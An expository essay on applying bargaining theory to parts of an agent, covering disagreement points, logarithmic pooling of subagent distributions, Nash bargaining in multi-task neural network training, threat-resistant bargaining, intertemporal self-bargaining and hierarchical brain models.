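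Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, objects that using the random dictator as the fallback penalizes risk-averse theories. Suppose a person has 60 percent credence in a theory that favours global health and 40 percent in one that favours fighting climate change. The first theory values health's share of the money at the square root of that share. A 60 percent chance of all the money is therefore worth only as much to it as a guaranteed 36 percent, and bargaining gives health about half the money instead of 60 percent. Using each theory's worst case as the fallback would reduce health's share to about 43 percent. If each theory owns its share from the start, health gets 60 percent.

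Lloyd also thinks that theorists should derive a disagreement point from the idea behind a model, not select it for its results. The market approach meets this standard better than Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's, but it has to assume the property rights. A person can make that assumption true by deciding to respect the shares, which is enough for a theory that gives advice.

A fallback point chosen by the theorist isn't enough to predict whether a dieter will eat the cake. Assigning hunger 30 percent of the evening would give it the endowment it lacks in Kocherlakota's game. But the planner can ignore hunger's share, whereas nobody can take away an endowment in that game. Drives also have no credences to determine the size of their shares.

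Any bargaining model also has to specify what each negotiation covers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine that Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to fund homeless people or reduce the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in two theories, and each assigns much higher stakes to a different decision. If the theories bargain over the decisions separately, a coin toss settles each one, and in their example both theories average 0. If they bargain over both at once, each concedes the decision where it has less at stake, and both get 9.

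Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a negotiation should cover whatever the person can decide at one time. Jenny can decide both questions together, so she should take the compromise. For drives, the equivalent question is whether hunger and the planner bargain over tonight's dinner or the whole week's meals. A person may be able to decide on either.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt used this problem as one argument against the bargaining approach. They tentatively preferred a rival in which the person chooses the option with the highest average value, weighted by credence. According to Kaczmarek and colleagues, the version published in 2024 has a milder conclusion, that bargaining is neither obviously better nor clearly worse than the rival.

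### Subagents as probability distributions

Lee and colleagues use a fallback that needs neither a lottery nor property. Each subagent in their model is a probability distribution with a logarithmic payoff, so it does best when the outcomes it considers most likely happen. A composite agent has a single distribution, P, which determines how often each outcome occurs.

They obtain P by logarithmic pooling. For each outcome, they multiply the subagents' probabilities together, each raised to the power of that subagent's weight, and then rescale the results to add up to 1. A subagent gains from joining if it expects a better payoff when P governs than when its own distribution, Pᵢ, does. The difference is its welfare gap:

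welfare gap = E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ]

E_P is the average when outcomes occur as often as P says, and E_Pᵢ is the average when they occur as often as Pᵢ says. Lee and colleagues show that this equals

H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ)

H measures how spread out a distribution is, and KL measures how far the pooled distribution P departs from the subagent's own distribution Pᵢ. P benefits the subagent only if H(P) is lower than H(Pᵢ) by more than the KL divergence.

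Suppose two subagents both strongly favour an evening at home but disagree about the alternatives, the cinema and a concert. The first assigns home, cinema and concert probabilities of (0.9, 0.07, 0.03), and the second assigns (0.9, 0.03, 0.07). If the outcome is drawn from a subagent's own distribution, the expected natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome is about −0.386.

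Log pooling with equal weights gives 0.9 for staying at home and √(0.07 × 0.03) ≈ 0.046 for each alternative. The three probabilities add up to about 0.992, so rescaling them to total 1 raises the probability of staying at home to 0.908. Each subagent now expects −0.381, so both gain slightly. They disagreed only about the alternatives, and pooling moved some probability from those to the outcome they both favour.

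| What governs the evening | Each subagent's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Its own distribution | −0.386 |
| The log pool | −0.381 |
| A coin toss between the two distributions | −0.403 |
| The other subagent's distribution | −0.420 |

Lee and colleagues prove that when there are only two outcomes and two subagents have different distributions, no weights can make one subagent better off without making the other worse off. The pooled probability always lies between the subagents' own probabilities. If one assigns staying at home a probability of 0.9 and the other assigns it 0.6, the pooled probability is between 0.6 and 0.9, which is bad for the first subagent.

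With three or more outcomes, every subagent can gain, as in the example, but some groups of subagents can't all gain under any weights.

Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the subagents' probabilities. It amounts to a random dictator, since averaging two distributions equally is the same as tossing a coin to choose between them. Lee and colleagues prove that it can't make any subagent better off without making another worse off. In the example, both subagents end up worse off, falling from −0.386 to −0.403.

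### Could a subagent ever govern alone?

All these results compare joining with a state in which the subagent's own distribution governs. For agents that start out separate, this is a reasonable fallback. Two people deciding whether to share a flat can keep living apart, and an engineer considering combining two trained models can still run either one alone.

As parts of an existing agent, the two subagents can't both get −0.386 by refusing, because only one distribution can govern the evening. The model's fallback gives every subagent at once the payoff it would get from a takeover that always succeeds, causes it no loss and never ends.

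Replacing this fallback with a random dictator changes the results. Suppose there are only two outcomes, staying at home and going out, and two subagents assign staying at home probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. If a fair coin toss picks which subagent's probabilities to use, the overall probability of staying at home is 0.75, compared with 0.786 under log pooling with equal weights.

| What governs the evening | First subagent (0.9) | Second subagent (0.6) |
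|---|---|---|
| Its own distribution | −0.325 | −0.673 |
| A coin toss between the two distributions | −0.655 | −0.612 |
| The log pool | −0.575 | −0.598 |

The first subagent does worse under pooling than it would governing alone, as the theorem requires, but both subagents do better than they would under the coin toss. So the theorem, though correct, doesn't show that two parts of one agent can't both gain from a deal when there are only two outcomes.

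Log pooling doesn't always beat a coin toss either. If the subagents have distributions of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.9, 0.05), each expects −1.62 from a coin toss and −1.70 from the log pool. Pooling raises the probability of the third outcome, which neither wants, from 0.05 to about 0.105.

Log pooling also gives subagents a veto that the welfare gap doesn't measure. Lee and colleagues point out that a subagent can rule out an outcome for the whole agent by assigning it zero probability. Their main results exclude this case by requiring every probability to be positive. A real drive with such a veto could protect itself without ever controlling the agent alone.

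### Tasks that share a network

When engineers train one neural network on several tasks, the fallback can be to leave the network unchanged, which is an outcome that can really occur. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) uses this fallback to deal with interference between tasks. At each step, the tasks "bargain" over a small change to the shared parameters. A task's payoff is approximately how much the change reduces its error, so every task gets 0 if the parameters stay the same.

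The algorithm chooses the change that maximizes the product of the tasks' improvements. With two tasks, it scales their gradients to the same length and adds them. If one gradient is ten times as long as the other, adding them unscaled would mostly help the task with the longer gradient, while the bargaining solution gives both tasks equal influence over the direction.

The product counts as a solution only if every task improves. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) therefore classifies the method as "non-conflicting". But no task can block a change, and the algorithm requires every task to improve because its designers chose that rule.

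After each step, the new parameters become the next fallback, much as a legislature falls back on last year's budget. In the earlier example, two tasks share one parameter, w, with errors of (w − 3)² for task A and (w − 1)² for task B. If w starts at 0, raising it in small steps helps both tasks until it reaches 1, where A's error is 4 and B's is 0. Bargaining ends there because any further increase would raise B's error. If w starts at 5, it falls to 3, where A's error is 0 and B's is 4. Minimizing the sum of the errors would lead to w = 2 from either starting point.

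Navon and colleagues assume that the tasks' gradients are linearly independent until no further change can help every task. The example has only one shared parameter, so it can't satisfy this assumption and illustrates only the fallback, not their convergence result. It shows how a fallback of no change can protect whichever task reaches its optimum first.

A task also has something close to an outside option, because an engineer could train a separate network for it. On QM9, a quantum chemistry benchmark, Navon and colleagues' method performed 62 percent worse than separate networks, averaged over the tasks, and simply adding the errors performed 178 percent worse. Their method was the best of the ten they compared, but at least some tasks would have done better with their own network. If separate networks were the fallback, the bargaining model would have those tasks refuse to share.

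Later work has applied the method to other parts of networks and other kinds of training. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) treats specialized parts of a network, called "experts", as the bargainers. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) uses Nash weights to train a language model on several objectives. In *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), the bargainers are groups of people whom a predictive model should treat fairly, and the fallback is a baseline predictor.

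A different approach leaves fallback payoffs out of the formula. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) describes the usual disagreement payoff as a penalty that someone assigns to each party to make it take part. Its proposed method, DiBS, needs only the direction each party wants to move in and the point each likes best. Each party pulls towards its favourite point, and pulls harder the further away that point is. In the one-parameter example, A pulls with a strength of 3 − w and B with w − 1, so the pulls balance at w = 2, whatever the starting value of w.

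*Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (Murthy, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) adapts DiBS to neural networks. The adapted method performed much better than existing methods when the tasks' errors were on badly matched scales. To make the calculation practical, it replaces each task's best point overall with the best point within a small distance of the current parameters. Anywhere between w = 1 and w = 3, these nearby points are equally far away in opposite directions, so their pulls cancel and w stays where it is. The current parameters again determine the outcome, although the formula contains no fallback.

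Foglia, Pisani and Colao (2026), in *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA*, start with a competitive phase. They give each task its own block of parameters and train each block to reduce only that task's error. Training continues until small changes to any one block would barely reduce its task's error. The errors at the end of this phase become the disagreement point for a second, cooperative phase. This disagreement point resembles the cold marriage in Lundberg and Pollak's model.

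In a test on a small network with three parts, each responsible for one region of a physics equation, the method outperformed several established ones. This fallback is more informative than a fallback of no change, because it reflects what each task can do for itself. But the engineer still decides which task owns which parameters. In the example with one parameter, giving w to A would produce a fallback of w = 3, and giving it to B would produce w = 1.

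### Should threats count?

Letting the parties choose their own fallbacks creates another problem, because they may choose them to hurt each other. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, a post by Diffractor on the forum LessWrong, discusses this problem in a bargaining solution called the CoCo value. Each party names what it would do if talks failed, and the two split the gains from cooperation equally. Each party therefore does best to name the action that maximizes its own payoff minus the other's.

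This rewards parties for inventing ways to hurt each other. Suppose one party becomes able to do something that makes no difference to its own welfare but that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid. The first party can then demand $500 for not doing it.

Diffractor proposes a fallback in which each party's action is its best response to the other's, so neither would want to change its action if talks failed. Foglia and colleagues use the same kind of fallback. Diffractor prefers a version in which the parties can coordinate through a shared random signal, like drivers at a traffic light. The parties still split the remaining gains equally.

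In the earlier example of a craving for alcohol and a plan to finish a law degree, the craving could threaten damage that would hurt the plan more than the craving. Under the CoCo approach, this threat would raise the craving's share from 2 to 2.35. Under Diffractor's proposal, the share would stay at 2, because carrying out the threat would leave the craving worse off. If the craving gained from drinking during the dispute, the damage would still count. The proposal therefore stops a party from gaining through spiteful threats, but a party whose ordinary behaviour hurts others keeps its advantage.

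Diffractor doesn't consider the problem solved. A game can have many equilibria of this kind, and the proposal includes no rule for choosing which one should be the fallback. With more than two parties, it is also unclear what a group could expect if it refused to cooperate with everyone else.

A commenter on the post defends extreme threats, arguing that an agent may do well to commit to a policy in advance even if carrying it out would later be harmful. The commenter also suggests that the disagreement point should reflect what really happens when bargaining breaks down, because otherwise a party might do better by letting the talks fail. Nobody observes the conflicts that an agreement prevents, so the commenter proposes assuming that some negotiations will fail and learning from those. For a dieter, this would mean looking at the evenings when the agreement between hunger and the planner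 broke down.

An agreement that ignores a party's threat is unstable only if that party would gain by carrying out the threat. The craving gets 2 from such an agreement and would get only 1.2 by carrying out its threat, so it would not gain by breaking the agreement.

In the midnight raids, by contrast, hunger and the planner fought every night over control worth 10, and hunger averaged 2 and the planner 6. A theorist who thought that force should not count might start from (0, 0) and give each of them 5, but the planner would then do better by fighting. An agreement can last only if hunger gets at least 2 and the planner at least 6, so hunger can get anything from 2 to 4. Starting from the payoffs of fighting and splitting the gain equally gives hunger 3, while the lasting agreement closest to an even split of the 10 gives it 4.

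## Whether the economic models apply to components at all

In the midnight raids, hunger would reject any agreement worth less than 2, because it could get 2 by fighting. This assumes that hunger can compare two payoffs and act on the difference. Economists seldom have to defend this assumption, because they study people, firms and governments. A union plainly wants something, can call a strike and will notice if the employer breaks a promise, but it isn't obvious that a drive like hunger can do any of these things.

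To apply the models to a component, a theorist needs five premises:

1. The component has a payoff distinct from that of the whole agent.
2. It has actions of its own.
3. It responds to the treatment it expects in future.
4. The other components notice what it does and respond.
5. It has a fallback payoff that someone could measure independently of the arrangement.

Each premise gives meaning to some part of the participation constraint. Without a payoff, neither side of the constraint has a value, and without actions, the component has no way to deviate. A component that ignores its future treatment has a discount factor of zero, so only its immediate gain counts. If the others never respond, breaking the agreement leads to the same future as keeping it. If nobody can measure the fallback, a theorist can give it whatever value fits the behaviour.

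### Little people in the head

A common complaint about models of inner bargaining is that they explain a person by putting smaller people inside. If we say someone ate cake because a craving wanted it, outwitted the planner and ignored its threats, we then have to explain how a craving can do those things.

Explaining a person by their components makes progress if the components are simpler than the person. Richard Ngo, who wants a theory of agents as coalitions of subagents, expects the division to end with subagents that have very narrow jobs, such as picking up a cup within the next second. Such a subagent has so little to plan that it hardly matters whether we call it a planner or a reflex. But a subagent that only picks up cups can't compare this week's treatment with next week's. A component has to be simple enough to explain the person and sophisticated enough to bargain. Hunger might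 be both, since learning from rewards is simple enough for a pigeon to do.

The theorist could also reply that they only mean the person behaves as if the parts were agents. Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" as the test, under which we should treat something as an agent if attributing beliefs and desires to it helps us predict it better. A corporation usually passes, but a crowd in a shopping centre probably doesn't. Kulveit has no satisfactory account of what makes a collection of agents a larger agent, and thinks we still lack the mathematics to describe agents within agents.

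This view doesn't require finding an explicit representation of a craving's payoff in the brain. *From dual systems to dual function* makes the related argument that theories dividing the mind into an impulsive system and a reflective one fail as causal explanations. It proposes that we read the two systems as functions, without assigning them to particular brain structures.

The "as if" defence justifies a bargaining model only by its predictions. *From selves to systems* (2019) reports that models with several inner agents have become popular for their purported ability to predict and explain errors in reasoning. If a model without bargaining predicts the same behaviour, a theorist who never claimed that the parts were real has no reason left to prefer the bargaining model.

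A component can also have a distinct payoff without having an independent interest. *The Evolution of Self-Control in the Brain* (Jiménez-Gómez, 2018) models a principal who designs an inner agent that has information the principal lacks. The agent's payoff can't depend on everything that matters, so the principal biases that payoff and gives the agent limited self-control. The resulting conflict is part of a design that serves the principal well. Similarly, a craving for sugar may conflict with a person's interests and still exist only because it usually served them.

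### Payoffs without moves

Components can have payoffs of their own and still have nothing to bargain with. This is the case in modular reinforcement learning, the approach used for simulated agents with a separate subagent for each bodily need. Each module learns to predict how much of its own kind of reward will follow from each available action. The agent adds up the modules' predictions for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

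Suppose an animal built this way has one module for food and one for water:

| Action | Food module | Water module | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the grain | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Go to the stream | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Go to the berries | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The animal goes to the berries, which give it some food and some water. Neither module offered or refused anything, though an observer might take the choice for a compromise between two drives. Even if the water module could get 5 by holding out, the choice would be the same, because the calculation doesn't use that number.

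Training corrects each module's estimates towards the reward that arrives, and doesn't reward the module for winning. A strategic water module would get its way by overstating the stream's value as 20, but this would produce large errors, and the module would learn to stop.

One version of the method accidentally includes something like a fallback. In this version, each module calculates its predictions as though it would choose every later action itself, so it overrates actions that are useful only to a module in sole charge. For example, the food module may put a high value on walking towards a distant food store, although the water module will turn the animal round halfway. Designers can fix this by training the modules on what the whole agent does next. The error resembles the assumption in Lee and colleagues' model that every subagent could govern alone.

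The earlier tests for strikes and panic attacks can also show whether a drive has actions in the sense that bargaining requires. If it does, its behaviour should eventually change when it no longer leads to concessions.

### Bargaining with tomorrow

A participation constraint can restrain only a component that cares about its future treatment. Many impulses don't seem to. The psychiatrist George Ainslie has a theory of how bargaining could still arise, but the parties in it are the same person at different times.

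Ainslie's *Recursive Self-Prediction* starts from hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls steeply over the first short delay and then more slowly. A simple version divides the reward by one plus the delay in days. Suppose cake is worth 6 at dinner, and skipping it is worth 10 the next day. At the table, the cake is worth 6 and skipping it is worth 10/2 = 5, so the person eats it. Three days earlier, the cake was worth 6/4 = 1.5 and skipping it was worth 10/5 = 2, so the person planned to skip it.

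Now suppose the person sees tonight as one of seven similar dinners. The values at tonight's table are:

| Tonight | The next six nights | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | No cake | 18.2 |
| No cake | No cake | 17.2 |
| Cake | Cake | 15.6 |
| No cake | Cake | 14.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between successive selves. Tonight's self would most like to be the only exception. But if the person expects tonight's choice to set the pattern, only the two middle rows are possible, and skipping the cake scores higher, at 17.2 against 15.6. Ainslie identifies the extra motivation from this expectation with willpower. Ainslie and Monterosso describe the relationship among a person's interests as "limited warfare".

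The fallback is the 15.6 that results if each self chooses alone. It is much easier to determine than hunger's fallback in the raids. A psychologist could estimate the person's discount curve from isolated choices about other rewards, then calculate the fallback without watching any diet succeed or fail.

A different gap in the theory is that it doesn't specify how many choices the person counts as one series. With three dinners in the series, eating cake every time is worth 11 and never eating it is worth 10.8, so the diet fails. With four, the values are 12.5 and 12.8, so the diet holds. If someone breaks a diet at Christmas, a theorist can always say that the person saw Christmas as a separate case.

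Successive selves are also poor models for components. A component such as hunger returns every evening, so it could in principle be rewarded or punished for what it did the day before. Tonight's self won't exist tomorrow to be rewarded or punished, so it gives up the cake only because it already cares a little about the days that follow.

Ainslie's theory doesn't require parts that interact. The psychologist Howard Rachlin objected that it did, and Ainslie and Gault (1997) replied in *Intention isn't indivisible* that it does not. *The will* (2005), a commentary on Ainslie's work, accepts that a commitment gets some of its force from what today's choice predicts, but argues that explaining this requires no analogy to bargaining between people. The arithmetic in the table supports the commentary, since it requires only one person who makes forecasts. Evidence that people keep resolutions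 by treating each choice as a precedent therefore wouldn't show that drives bargain.

### Components that the agent can rewrite

The rest of an agent may have no reason to make concessions to a component that it could change. An employer can't retrain a union to enjoy low pay, but a person who cuts out sugar for long enough may stop craving it, and an engineer can change a tendency in a neural network by training the network further.

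The planner might concede to a component because changing it is hard. Suppose hunger has to get at least 2 a day to keep to a diet, and a hard month of retraining would lower this to 0.5. The planner would then gain 1.5 a day. With a discount factor of 0.9 and gains that start tomorrow, this is worth 1.5 × 0.9/0.1 = 13.5. If the planner would lose more than 13.5 by retraining hunger, it does better to concede. If it would lose less, it does better to retrain, and hunger's power to raid the kitchen earns hunger nothing in the long run. The possibility of rewriting a component therefore limits what the component can demand but doesn't always reduce this to zero.

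One writer on subagents distinguishes managed from unmanaged ones. Suppose a process that wants caffeine sets up a smaller process to fetch coffee, but the coffee machine is broken and the parent process decides on tea. The parent now needs the coffee process to give up rather than drag the person to a café across town. The writer suggests that minds control such processes with blind spots, off-switches and penalties they can't resist. An unmanaged subagent can refuse changes to itself, though the difference between managed and unmanaged subagents is one of degree.

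The bargaining models don't suit the errand to get coffee, because cancelling it requires no compensation. They suit the drive to breathe much better, since the planner can neither switch it off nor change it by reasoning. Hunger falls between these two cases. Kulveit notes that people sometimes suppress their parts or try to delete them, and that some run an "internal dictatorship".

The same writer reports that close management makes subagents weaker, because the controls that block one unwanted thought also block many useful ones. If this is right, rewriting a component has a further disadvantage. But the claim rests on personal observation, and the disadvantages of rewriting would have to be measured for each component.

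### A centre that gives orders

Some economists model the brain without bargaining. *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2005) models a forward-looking system and an impulsive one over two periods. The impulsive system wants to consume a lot and work little in the current period. The forward-looking system cares about both periods and can impose any rule on the impulsive system, but it can't observe how much the impulsive system currently values consumption.

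The model has "no individual rationality constraint", meaning no participation constraint. The only limits on the rules are the lifetime budget, a maximum amount of work and a requirement that consumption not be negative. The impulsive system has no fallback because it can't refuse.

The impulsive system still has some influence because it knows how much it values consumption and the forward-looking system doesn't. If the forward-looking system simply allowed more consumption whenever that value was high, the impulsive system would always act as if it were high. The forward-looking system can therefore allow a choice between amounts only if consuming more today also means working more today. The published version, *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization* (2008), finds that in some conflicts the best rule is a cap on consumption. Brocas and Carrillo cite evidence for conflict within the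 brain and for limits on what its systems can learn about each other, but they say there is "no evidence yet" for their assumption that the forward-looking system is in charge.

*Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2012) applies the same approach to attention. A coordinator divides a fixed supply of processing resources among three systems. It has information about how much a simple movement task needs, but not about how much two mental tasks need. Each system's payoff depends only on performance in its own task, which falls with the square of the shortfall in resources. The coordinator maximizes a weighted sum of the three performances.

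Suppose it has 10 units to give out. The movement task needs 14, and a shortfall there matters a quarter as much as the same shortfall in a mental task. Each mental task needs somewhere between 0 and 10, with every amount equally likely. The best rule then guarantees 4 units to each mental system. If one asks for less than 4, it gets everything it asks for, and the limit on the other rises. For an easy task that needs 3 and a hard one that needs 8, the division is:

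| Task | Needs | Gets if the coordinator knows the needs | Gets if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy mental task | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Hard mental task | 8 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Movement | 14 | 4 | 2.7 |

The system with the easy task does six times as well when the coordinator can't tell what it needs. It makes no threat and requires no information about the other systems, not even that they exist. Private information can therefore give a component some of the influence that a fallback gives a bargainer.

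The coordinator chose the guarantee of 4 units, and the system can't secure that amount for itself, so it isn't a security level. If movement mattered as much as the mental tasks, the best guarantee would fall to 0.4, and the model would allow a guarantee of 0. Alonso and colleagues include constraints for total supply, honest requests and non-negative allocations, but none requiring that a system's allocation be acceptable to it.

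These models differ most clearly in what they assume about a failure to agree:

| Model | What happens without agreement | Can a party refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Two people who share risk | Each eats its own endowment | Yes |
| Successive selves | Each self takes what it prefers at the time | Yes |
| Forward-looking and impulsive systems | The question doesn't arise | No |
| Coordinator and task systems | The question doesn't arise | No |
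| Modules with summed values | The question doesn't arise | No |

### Choosing the fallback after seeing the behaviour

Suppose that hunger has a payoff, acts on it, looks ahead and faces a planner that responds. A theorist still needs a number for its fallback. In the raids, where 10 was available by agreement and the two parties split the gains equally,

hunger's share = (10 + hunger's fallback − the planner's fallback) / 2

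Suppose hunger and the planner divide 10 units, and each gets its fallback plus half of what remains. If hunger gets 3, its fallback must be 4 lower than the planner's, and if it gets 7, its fallback must be 4 higher. A theorist who infers the fallbacks from the split can explain any share from 0 to 10, so no split could show that the model is wrong.

Saunders proved which allocations are efficient in limited-commitment models when the parties can respond to a defection with any equilibrium, not only autarky. An allocation is efficient in this sense if it is the best the parties can do given some such response.

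If a theorist leaves the punishment unspecified, almost any allocation counts as efficient as long as it never leaves anyone worse off than under autarky, a condition economists call individual rationality. The allocation must also use up all the resources, and the total value of future consumption must be finite at the prices the allocation implies. Saunders calls these three conditions "very weak".

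In Saunders's example, two people take turns being rich. Each period, the rich person has 2/3 of the total and the other has 1/3. Utility is the natural logarithm of consumption, and β is 0.75. If defection leads to autarky, the two can sustain equal shares when β is at least about 0.71, so the standard theory predicts that the rich person keeps 0.50 of the total.

Suppose we observe the rich person keeping 0.55 instead. The standard theory has failed, but a milder punishment rescues it. The value of this plan to the rich person is −2.735. Someone who defects eats 2/3 today, which is worth ln(2/3) = −0.405. The plan is therefore the best one available if

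−2.735 = −0.405 + 0.75 × (value from tomorrow on)

The value from tomorrow on must be about −3.107, whereas autarky would give −3.206. To get the higher value, Saunders assumes that after a defection the two switch to a plan in which whoever is rich keeps about 0.642. Both still share a little, so the punishment is slightly milder for each than autarky.

The same calculation works for other shares:

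| Share the rich person keeps | Share the rich keep after a defection, if this is to be the best plan |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.655 to 0.667 (autarky) |
| 0.52 | 0.648 |
| 0.55 | 0.642 |
| 0.57 | 0.640 |

Varying the assumed fallback between 0.655 and 0.640 is enough to account for every split from equal sharing to 0.57. Nobody could observe a difference that small in the fallback, because it is a punishment that is never carried out.

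In this example, the condition about finite value still rules out shares of 4/7 (about 0.571) or more. Above 4/7, even the person who is rich today would gain if the two agreed to share more, so the temptation to defect can't explain why they don't. But the theory allows every share between 0.50 and 0.57, so it loses most of its testability.

Saunders concludes that economists should more carefully model the institutions that punish defection. For components, this means measuring the fallback before looking at the arrangement that the fallback is supposed to explain.

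The best objection is that nobody can measure a component's fallback, meaning what it would get if the bargain broke down. While a diet holds, the raids it prevents don't happen, so nobody can observe how they would turn out. If an experimenter breaks the diet on purpose, the planner may throw out the biscuits, and the experimenter will have measured a different fallback. Couples present the same difficulty, but the British child benefit reform got around it because the change in what each spouse controlled came from outside the couple. An experimenter could do the same for a dieter by varying how easy the kitchen is to reach, estimating hunger's chance of success on one set of nights and then predicting what the diet allows on another.

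The theorist also has to say in advance which fallback applies. Taking control, withholding effort, damaging a shared resource and triggering a breakdown each give a component a different payoff. Suppose careful measurements put hunger's fallback at 2 if it can keep raiding the kitchen and at 0 if the planner suppresses it. If the planner's fallback is 6 in both cases, hunger should get 3 in the first case and 2 in the second. A theorist who chooses between these fallbacks after seeing the result can claim success either way, even though both measurements are sound.

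### Coalitions and their critics

Models that add up components' utilities using fixed weights avoid the problem because they need no fallback, but Ngo thinks they leave out something important. His case for what he calls coalitional agency begins with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Under fairly natural assumptions, if several expected-utility maximizers merge into one, the merged agent must maximize a weighted average of their utilities.

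Suppose Alice and Bob each value every slice of cake equally. The merged agent gives all the cake to whichever of them its weights favour. If the weights are equal, the agent is indifferent to who gets the cake, and the slightest incentive could send all of it to one of them. Alice and Bob could toss a coin, but the loser would have a strong reason to back out. Each also has to trust what the other says they want.

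Ngo therefore expects coalitions to adopt procedures in which each member's best strategy is to act honestly, as when one person cuts the cake and the other chooses. He suggests that a mind could use something like a prediction market to settle beliefs, an auction to select plans and a vote to settle values.

Critics have defended the weighted average. If Alice and Bob don't yet know which of them will be cheaper to supply, both may agree to give that person all the cake, since each then expects more cake on average. If extra slices matter less to someone who already has plenty, maximizing a weighted sum divides the cake anyway. More generally, any deal that can't be improved for one party without hurting the other maximizes some weighted sum, with a coin toss where there are ties. Ngo accepts much of this for ideal bargainers, but replies that real ones would misreport what they want, and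 that building the merged agent often means giving one party power that the other wouldn't trust it with.

Both of Ngo's worries depend on what a party could do after the merger. Alice can leave if she loses the toss, but a drive that loses can back out only if it has one of the substitutes for leaving. A module in modular reinforcement learning has none of these substitutes.

Another critic doubts that capable agents need subagents. A chess program, for example, can search ahead using one fixed scoring rule. The critic also points to the Portuguese man o' war, which looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of specialized organisms that can't survive apart. They work together so closely that it is more useful to treat the colony as one animal. On this view, selection turns the members of a successful coalition into parts of a machine. Ngo answers that separate subagents are useful to any agent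 that can't foresee everything, because one subagent can object to a clever plan for reasons that another can't express. He also says the theory needs much more mathematics before it is a proper one.

The man o' war is an awkward case for applying bargaining theory to components. Its members can't leave, and this seems to have removed most of the conflict between them instead of changing its terms. Human drives still conflict, as when someone breaks a diet. But conflict alone doesn't show that drives bargain, since the two modules in the animal that went to the berries also conflicted without bargaining.

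### An experiment with an unused default

A single choice can't distinguish bargaining from fixed weights. Suppose hunger and the planner divide 100 minutes, and each values its time at the square root of the number of minutes it gets. Equal fixed weights give each 50 minutes. The Nash bargaining solution gives the same split if both have a deadlock payoff of 0.

If a new habit raises hunger's deadlock payoff to 4, bargaining gives hunger about 66 minutes. Fixed weights still give it 50, because the possible divisions and their values haven't changed. Someone who saw only the 66 could explain it with fixed weights of 58 and 42 percent. To tell the two models apart, an experimenter therefore has to change the fallback while keeping the options and the wants the same.

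Hungrier male mice spent less time mating, but this doesn't show that the economic models apply to components. Hunger makes food more valuable, so a model with fixed weights predicts the same result.

A better experiment would offer an animal a fixed list of mixtures of food and water. If the animal made no choice within a minute, a machine would deliver a default, and the animal could still choose afterwards. The default would at first be nothing, and later some food and no water, which is worse overall than the mixture the animal normally picks. If the animal gives its drives fixed weights, it should keep picking the same mixture, but if its drives bargain, it should shift towards mixtures with more food, even if it chooses so quickly that the machine rarely delivers the default.

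Removing the default after introducing it would test for limited commitment. Under limited commitment, a food default better than what hunger was already getting should have an effect that lasts after the default is removed, as a wife's past raise does in the household studies.

| Theory | The default becomes food | The default becomes nothing again |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Same mixture | Same mixture |
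| New bargain in every session | More food | The old mixture returns |
| Limited commitment | More food, if the default beats hunger's current share | The extra food remains |

Habit could also make the increase in food last. To check, the experimenter could give other animals the richer mixture for the same number of sessions without letting them choose, then see whether they go back to the old mixture.

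The default might also work by drawing attention to food, or by changing what the animal regards as normal, as past effort did for the monkeys that judged their work against a reference point. A control group should therefore see and receive the same food equally often, but at times unrelated to whether they had made a choice. If both groups moved equally far towards food, the result would not support bargaining. If only the animals whose indecision produced food moved, the result would be hard to explain with fixed weights.
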